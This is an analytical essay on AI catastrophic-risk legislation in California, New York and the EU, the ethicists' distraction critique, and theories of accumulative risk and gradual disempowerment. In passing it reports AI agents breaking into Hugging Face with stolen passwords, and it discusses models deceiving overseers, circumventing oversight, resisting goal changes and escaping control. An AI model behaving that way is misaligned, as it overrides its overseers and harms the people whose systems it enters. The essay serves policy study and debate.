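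Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and use outside evaluators. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. About every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of risks from using models inside the company. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

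Amendments weakened SB 53 somewhat before it passed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a July 2025 version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. A later analysis for the California Legislature also lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to be subject to all the law's duties.

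New York followed a similar course. In June 2025, legislators passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of harm on that scale. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

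The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition almost word for word, including the clause on evading control, and drops the ban on deployment. It is stricter than SB 53 in a few places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, describe their safety practices "in detail", and file a statement of who owns and runs the company before they operate a large model in the state. They also pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

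### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead uses the concept of "systemic risk", which it defines without specifying a number of deaths. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the European market, either through the models' wide use or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

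On its own, that definition could include almost anything, from a pandemic to widespread discrimination. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models narrows it. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Independent experts finished the Code in July 2025, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, was one of the chairs.

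The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to having goals changed, and power-seeking. Nick Bostrom's argument is recognisable in that list. SB 53 also covers a model that evades control, but gives no reason why it might.

The Act requires developers to test these models, including adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the Code also write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it obeys the Act. These duties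 began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Status, December 2026 | Models covered | Size of harm | Is loss of control included? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Mass casualties or $500 million | Only by implication | Safety protocol, tests, shutdown capability, yearly audit, reports within 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk |
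| SB 53 (California) | In effect since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Yes | Published framework, risk summaries, reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Same as SB 53, with reports within 72 hours and an ownership statement |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No number | Yes, in the Code | Tests, risk reduction, framework, outside evaluation, reports within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

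### Fifty deaths or eight billion

Defining catastrophic risk by a number of deaths turns a philosophical argument into a legal test that an attorney general can apply. The attorney general can ask whether a company assessed its model for harms that could kill more than 50 people without settling whether superintelligence is possible. Americans who would dismiss a law against human extinction also have fewer objections to a law that covers a familiar danger such as nerve gas.

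The law treats all catastrophes above its threshold of 50 deaths alike, even though the size of the possible loss was the original reason for putting alignment first. Suppose one flaw in a model has a 1 percent chance of killing 100 people, and another has a 0.01 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected deaths are 1 and 800,000. Both catastrophes would exceed the threshold, but the smaller one is a hundred times more likely, so a company that only wants to avoid having a catastrophe on its record will start with the flaw that could cause it.

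Human extinction might not count as a catastrophic risk under either American law. Both require the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but neither defines those words. A company's lawyers could argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, which only some experts believe in, is not foreseeable or material. If they are right, the laws would not cover the danger their original supporters cared about most until many more people agreed that it was real.

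The words "single incident" exclude gradual disempowerment and most of what worries Daron Acemoglu. Both American laws also exempt lawful activity by the federal government. The threshold may be hard to change as people learn more. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's Department of Technology will review every year which models and developers the law should cover, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

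### Disclosure and alignment research

The most useful provision in SB 53 for alignment researchers may be the requirement that a developer's framework describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The RAISE Act has the same requirement. To address this risk sensibly, a company needs to know whether its model would deceive the people supervising it, and finding that out is technical alignment work. Companies therefore have a legal reason to run such tests, in addition to any voluntary one.

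Neither American law requires a developer to take any specific action in response to a bad result. SB 53 requires it to describe its "mitigations", which could be alignment training, a filter on the model's answers or a lock on the server room. The law also punishes companies for departing from their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. However, a company must publish its reasons within 30 days of materially changing its framework, which makes weakening a commitment a little embarrassing.

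Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does provide for whistleblowers by protecting employees who report a catastrophic danger.

Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in was a critical safety incident under SB 53. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were in a cybersecurity test, which was presumably not meant to provoke deception, so the break-in might qualify. SB 1047 would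 have covered it more easily, because its wording only required that a model acting on its own make critical harm demonstrably more likely. California also keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, from January 2027, so researchers elsewhere will learn little from them about how models go wrong.

SB 53 could help those researchers directly. Many academics can't afford to experiment on large models, and the law sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research on AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". But the plan goes ahead only if the legislature funds it, and alignment research would compete with every other kind of research that benefits the public.

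The EU's Code goes further than the American laws. Developers must reduce risks to a level they can justify as acceptable, and the Code explicitly names misalignment as a source of risk they must consider. They still choose how to meet these requirements. A company could conclude that its model is too weak to escape anyone's control, which would be a sound conclusion if the model is weak.

### The bill that would ban superintelligence

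On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill meant to match the scale of the original argument. It has not passed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity." Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, adds that it covers systems able to destroy humanity.

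The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The prohibition covers systems well below superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it extends to systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that any one of these traits is enough for a ban, and that the ability to automate AI research is one of them. The sponsors' press release described current models as able to do this. By their account, the bill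 would outlaw systems that companies already run, which may be what they intend.

The bill would ban a superintelligence even if it did exactly what people wanted, so no result in alignment research could make one lawful. For lesser systems, the bill might create more demand for alignment research than any of the other laws, because the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. But alignment researchers sometimes build deceptive models to learn how to detect deception. According to Reason, the bill would ban developing, possessing or funding any system that has a listed trait, so it would make those experiments a crime unless it exempts research.

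Some of those who signed in support work on the technology. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told Cappelletti that the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, agrees that the country needs an AI agency and perhaps a pause of some years, until there are better ideas about regulation and alignment. He opposes a permanent ban by one country alone and still treats alignment as the eventual remedy. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

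### Loss of control outlasts extinction

Politicians have been more willing to name the cause of an AI catastrophe than its scale. Both American laws and the EU's Code mention a model escaping its makers' control, but always alongside weapons and hacking, where a person may be to blame. Only the ban bill mentions extinction, and according to Cappelletti it is unlikely to pass.

The statutes partly reflect the concern that a catastrophe could be irreversible. Developers have to assess a model by the time they release it, and the EU also expects them to reduce the risk. SB 1047 would have required them to start before training, which is when Bostrom's argument implies the work should be done. But incident reports help only if people survive the first serious failure.

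None of these laws requires a developer to fund alignment research. A company in California can comply by measuring how dangerous its model is and publishing a summary. The ban's sponsors would prefer that nobody build the most dangerous models.

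## The ethicists' argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Zoe Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 focused on hypothetical dangers and largely left out demonstrable ones came out of a wider dispute. Many researchers in the AI ethics community believe that talk of extinction distracts the public, governments and funders from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Daron Acemoglu makes a similar argument about jobs and power. The ethicists tend to be more hostile because they also suspect the motives of those who warn of extinction.

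### From the pause letter to AlgorithmWatch

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, one of its co-authors, had overseen ethical AI research at Google and then moved to Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she objected that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Her co-authors Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender criticised the letter on Twitter. A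 pause would have slowed the technology all three had been criticising, so they were mostly disputing the letter's reasons for one.

Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, then criticized the ideas behind the letter in a paper with Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism and now opposes it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They think the AGI movement still has many of the eugenicists' prejudices and uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

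Even if this history is accurate, it isn't evidence about whether a misaligned system would be dangerous. The paper's engineering argument is better. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres think nobody can build a system to be safe if its uses are undefined. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what load it has to carry, but a system meant to do everything has no such specification. They therefore urge researchers to stick to defined tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose movement they blame, also wants people to stop building general systems.

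Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's science office, were more conciliatory. In a July 2023 editorial for *Science*, excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, they pointed out that big companies were investing in AI safety while cutting teams that dealt with harm from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson called the technical agenda for AI safety "inadequate" and asked for a sociotechnical one, in which researchers study a model together with the people and institutions around it. They wanted it to cover potential dangers as well as current ones.

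The fullest version of the argument comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the group takes long-term risks seriously. But they think that assuming superintelligence is coming leads people to debate how to align it and to stop asking what kinds of AI they want, or who should build them.

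These critics make three claims that need different kinds of evidence. They claim that concern about extinction takes attention and money away from addressing present harms, that talk of extinction serves AI companies, and that the danger is too speculative to be a good basis for policy.

### The argument in premises

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, so Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated it as a philosophical argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects, and the second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from real harm. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

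| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. Money could go to both problems |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Academics and civil society groups also take part | Unlikely. Executives were already powerful | It could |
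| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Not mainly, as of 2024 | Unlikely. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 | In principle |

All four effects need evidence, and so does the second premise, which critics tend to assume. A company could raise billions for AI and also spend more on fairness research.

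Some of the evidence against the critics is thin too. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That shows a company protecting its brand, but not what its lobbyists tell legislators. Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is also weaker evidence now, because he signed SB 53 a year later. But he had signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024, so California managed to legislate on both catastrophic risk and present harm.

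The reconstruction is also easier to refute than the argument itself, because it requires all four effects to hold. An actual critic could concede three and rely on the fourth. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. Still, asking what caused what is the right approach, and few of the critics had done it.

### What people thought after reading the headlines

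In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested the claim about attention directly. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with another 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

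One group in each experiment read five headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

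The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised the rating of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could be chance.

One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Testing dozens of hypotheses tends to produce a few striking results by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests and got a *p*-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every kind of outcome instead of only one, the ratings were 0.11 points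 higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The *p*-value for that result implies that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. So Hoes and Gilardi are probably right that reading about extinction does not make people care much less about bias or misinformation.

Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but gave the two about the same score for impact. Extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring decision, so either many participants weren't picturing extinction or they used the scale loosely. The experiments therefore show little about what people would neglect if they came to believe that AI was likely to kill them.

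The experiments also tested the effect of five headlines read in one sitting, not years of news coverage, on volunteers from an online panel. Participants could rate extinction as more worrying without lowering their score for bias, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget must give less to one cause if it gives more to another. The first two experiments did ask people to rank dangers, which forces a choice, but the published test of the distraction hypothesis uses the ratings.

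The experiments measured public concern, but the critics care at least as much about budgets, laws and research careers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that the result counts against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals, but doesn't settle whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide documented harms.

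### Rivals or complements

The usual reply to the critics is that worry about one danger from AI makes people more willing to deal with the others. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is mostly in AI safety, points out that this can be true because the total amount of attention and money need not be fixed.

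Suppose funders make 100 grants, 20 for AI safety and 80 for AI ethics. If alarm about extinction raises the total to 150 and safety gets 60 of them, ethics gets 90, which is more grants than before but a smaller share, 60 percent instead of 80. One ethicist could reasonably feel crowded out while another correctly reported that the field was growing.

Häggström cites a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald, which found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after the pause letter. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 could explain that growth, as they could the growth in investment, so the figures show only that AI ethics did not lose attention or resources overall. A small 2023 experiment by Friedrich found that people who had first thought about AI safety were more willing to support action on problems such as bias.

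Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, has given up the distraction argument, saying in 2025 that he had been wrong about it, and not only about individual opinions. He argued that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the people focused on extinction and the people focused on present harm had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

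AlgorithmWatch answers that the two kinds of work could help each other in theory, but not while one side uses a method that always puts extinction first. Multiplying even a tiny chance of extinction by trillions of future lives gives a number that outweighs any present harm. This is a good objection to that kind of longtermism, but much of the case for alignment no longer depends on counting future lives. Charles Jones counted only people now alive, and Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley recommended that governments do the same. Counted this way, extinction is a very large harm that a government can weigh against others. If each extra dollar for safety research also does less good than the last, at some point the next dollar should go elsewhere.

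Another answer is that joining forces narrows the range of remedies. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include the ethicists' concerns about harm to individuals and communities as well as threats to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that the speech still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'". A welfare agency's fraud detector could be perfectly safe in the engineering sense even if the agency should not be using it. People who ask only whether the product is safe may not consider whether it should be used at all.

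The European Union's Code of Practice gives the critics some support. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023. The following year, Yoshua Bengio became a chair of one of the groups writing the Code (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). The Code's signatories must always assess loss of control, but they don't always have to assess discrimination, although the AI Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk. Other parts of the Act deal with discrimination, so this doesn't prove that Europe neglected it.

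Their evidence about money is weaker. Loi and colleagues report, citing a 2023 LessWrong post, that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. This shows that one funder took alignment seriously. To show that the money was diverted from work on present harms, they would have to find projects on those harms that lost funding because of it, or that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have supported.

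### Who gains from talk of extinction

AlgorithmWatch argues that the catastrophic-risk argument suits companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. They keep those profits if AI stays under control, and profits won't matter if it kills everyone. Meanwhile, they can look responsible by pointing to their safety research.

That is true of talk about extinction, but not of the rules that people who believed in the risk later proposed. SB 1047 and the punitive damages Gabriel Weil argued for could both have been expensive for developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which suggests they did not want fear of extinction to shape the law.

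A critic could quite plausibly reply that companies like the fear of catastrophe but dislike regulation. That is a reason to pass laws against the feared dangers, as the bill's sponsors tried to do, rather than to stop discussing them. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be hard to explain if the company wanted those risks publicized.

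The warning may be true no matter who benefits from it. But a company's interest in the warning is a good reason to distrust the remedy it prefers, including self-regulation.

### Speculation as a basis for policy

The claim that the danger is too speculative matters more than the other two, as Häggström recognises. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, who calls existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, money spent on reducing the risk is wasted even if it distracts nobody from present harm; otherwise, the ethicists are trying to silence a warning that people need to hear.

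Loi and colleagues make the most careful case that the risk is a poor guide to policy. They object that its probability comes from polls of experts, who can offer only personal judgements about something that has never happened, and that calculations based on these numbers look more rigorous than they are. Jones's 2025 paper illustrates their concern, because a mismatch of units made the difference between heavy spending and none.

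But it doesn't follow that governments should ignore the danger. People who ignore it have also judged its probability, usually without explaining how. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of an AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Like the comparison with home insurance, though, this argument doesn't show that spending to reduce the danger would work.

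Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues also speculate. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy until governments can't cooperate against existential threats, and they call this route to collapse about as plausible as misalignment. They offer no evidence for the comparison, though they say their claim of a bias against such complicated routes needs more research. Acting on this possibility would be sensible for the same reason that acting on misalignment is.

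Häggström complains that AI ethicists rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for existential risk, and that the explanations they do give tend to fail. He is not neutral, and his only example is a debate he took part in. But none of AlgorithmWatch's objections addresses Nick Bostrom's claim that systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being switched off.

### What the dispute did to alignment research

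Alignment researchers lost some allies in the dispute. *Stochastic Parrots* drew on deep knowledge of how training data shapes what a model does, which ought to interest anyone trying to control one. But the two communities seldom write papers together, and each came to doubt the other's good faith. Yudkowsky told Reed Albergotti of Semafor that most people who study AI bias "have been very scornful of extinction risk". He guessed that they were widening the meaning of "safety" to kill efforts to prevent extinction (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*). Nelson replied that the term had always been broad and that the British government was the one trying to narrow it.

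The quarrel over the word also had political consequences. Someone who attended a federal advisory meeting in March 2024 told Albergotti of a worry that conservatives would come to equate "AI safety" with "woke AI". Alignment researchers could then lose support over content moderation disputes they had taken no part in.

But criticism like Lazar and Nelson's also brought some people together. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), where AI safety researchers talked to people who study fairness and accountability. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) proposed extending safety research to the social systems around AI. Their group included the alignment researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger. They acknowledge past conflict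 between the two camps but find that both camps want many of the same results.

The dispute also forced defenders to be more explicit. Häggström set out the case for existential risk as a short list of premises, and Swoboda and colleagues asked for evidence of cause and effect where both sides had been trading accusations. But the arguments that improved were mostly about whether extinction deserves attention. Few of the critics asked whether alignment research actually makes systems safer, which Jones had found so hard to answer. Sceptical outsiders could usefully have pressed that question. Gebru and Torres came closest when they objected that nobody can test a system that has no defined purpose.

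### The critics after the break-ins

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The leading critics of extinction talk did not change their minds, though NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that Coxon's resignation gave new energy to the charge that companies were racing to build AI that people can't control.

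In an interview with WIRED that month, which Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Gebru asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She said that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built it to be so flimsy, not whether it was ethical or sentient. In October, after she won a Right Livelihood Award, she said that the leaders of SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports that she called claims of existential risk overblown and accused the companies of "regulatory capture", by which she meant lobbying to police themselves so that existing laws would not make them liable. Duran (2026) introduced a November interview with her, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing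 scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

The bridge is a good analogy for responsibility. OpenAI should answer for what its agents did, whatever was going on inside them. But engineers also investigate why a bridge fell, and the analogy helps less with explaining the agents' behavior. Unlike a bridge, the agents used stolen passwords to pursue a goal, and a company that wants to prevent another break-in has to find out why its models do this. Researchers can study that without deciding whether the models are sentient.

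California's lawsuit against OpenAI combines the two approaches by applying existing laws, as Gebru would presumably want, to failures that alignment researchers study.

Left-wing journalists disagreed more openly. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on September 14, Lennard (2026) argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI war machines while executives get rich. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation the same day, Futrelle (2026) advised readers to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". Both writers attacked the industry, but only Lennard thought fear of AI was helping it.

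### Scale and remedy

These critics most firmly reject the catastrophic-risk argument's claims about scale. Gebru thinks the claims of existential risk are overblown. AlgorithmWatch accepts that AI may do great harm in the long run but refuses to rank extinction above every other concern.

They also place the cause in the decisions of the people who build, sell and use the system, rather than in the system's goals. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Stuart Russell's vacuum cleaner also went wrong through its makers' mistake. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Nelson led, treats safety partly as preventing unintended harm, according to Tech Policy Press. A system that Gebru would call "faulty, unreliable" may well also be misaligned.

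The critics say little about irreversibility, but some of them still favor acting early. AlgorithmWatch wants robust guardrails for an uncertain future, and Gebru and Torres advise against building general systems, a step that would take effect sooner than any of the duties in SB 53. The critics reject technical alignment research as the main remedy. They prefer audits, liability, protection for people's rights, and a public that can decide not to use a system at all.

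## Philosophers widen the meaning of existential risk and AI safety

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that everyday harms from AI, such as deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs, could lead to an existential catastrophe. Ethicists who call talk of extinction a distraction usually treat these harms and extinction as separate problems. If Kasirzadeh is right, the AI ethics and AI safety communities have been studying different stages of the same problem.

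### Many small harms and one shock

In the usual picture of existential risk, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", a misaligned superintelligence takes over abruptly, and humanity dies out or never recovers. In her "accumulative" alternative, many less powerful AI systems each do limited damage, weakening markets, institutions and public trust until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

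A superintelligence would be a single source of harm with access to nearly everything, and each gain in resources would help it gain more. In the accumulative case, each AI system disrupts only part of society, and the damage spreads to other parts connected to it. Society may recover for a while between disruptions, but it gradually becomes less able to absorb them.

Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals hack people's refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars while governments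 are too busy with their own crises to respond together.

The story is a poor test of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh says a modest shock could be enough once society is fragile, but an attack that blacks out three continents would be a catastrophe in any society. She would need to show that today's world could recover from the same attack but the world of 2040 could not.

It is even harder to show that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from that disruption. She also allows for a weaker and much more believable claim, that accumulated harm could end in a catastrophe short of an existential one.

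Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI to address decisive risks, much as treaties limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of agencies to monitor how harms combine, as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. She also asks safety researchers to give "equal attention" to how social harms build up. One scenario is weak support for equal attention, since she doesn't estimate the probability of either kind of catastrophe or say how anyone would recognise the point of no return. But the monitoring would be useful even if only her weaker claim is true.

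### Losing influence while everything works

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slow catastrophe that needs no shock. The group includes AI safety researchers such as David Krueger, so some of the pressure to widen the argument came from the community that first made it.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because none of these systems can run without people. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because they do useful work too. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, money stops going mainly to workers, and businesses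 have less reason to produce what workers want.

Governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to educate people and extend their rights. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them, and the same would be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. In culture, an ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without any human believers.

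Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy government to repair a broken economy only shifts the burden onto the government. If the state taxes AI and gives everyone an income, people come to depend on the state just when it no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the profits on lobbying, and countries that hold back may lose out to those that don't.

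People could end up richer than they are now but have no say in how civilisation uses its resources. In the extreme case, AI outcompetes them for land and energy until they can't afford to live. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or even disobeying its owner.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A superintelligence pursues a goal its makers did not intend | Many systems do limited harm, often because people misuse them | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state |
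| Signs beforehand | Possibly none | Crime, unemployment, mistrust | Possibly rising prosperity |
| Does it need an outside shock? | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Extinction or lasting loss of control | Permanent collapse of civilisation | Lasting loss of influence, perhaps extinction |

Ordinary statistics would give some warning of the decline Kasirzadeh describes, but they might look excellent during gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose new measures, such as the share of GDP that goes to AI and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) look for patterns of disempowerment among individual users in real chatbot use, asking whether people see reality accurately and act on their own values.

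### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, objects that in both accounts society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects political blocs to form for and against AI, and the United States, China and Europe to follow different paths.

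His "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectations of superintelligence become strong enough to redirect AI development, whether or not superintelligence arrives. A warning of disempowerment could then turn out to be wrong because it persuaded people to prevent the disempowerment. Congress passing the bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence would be a good example.

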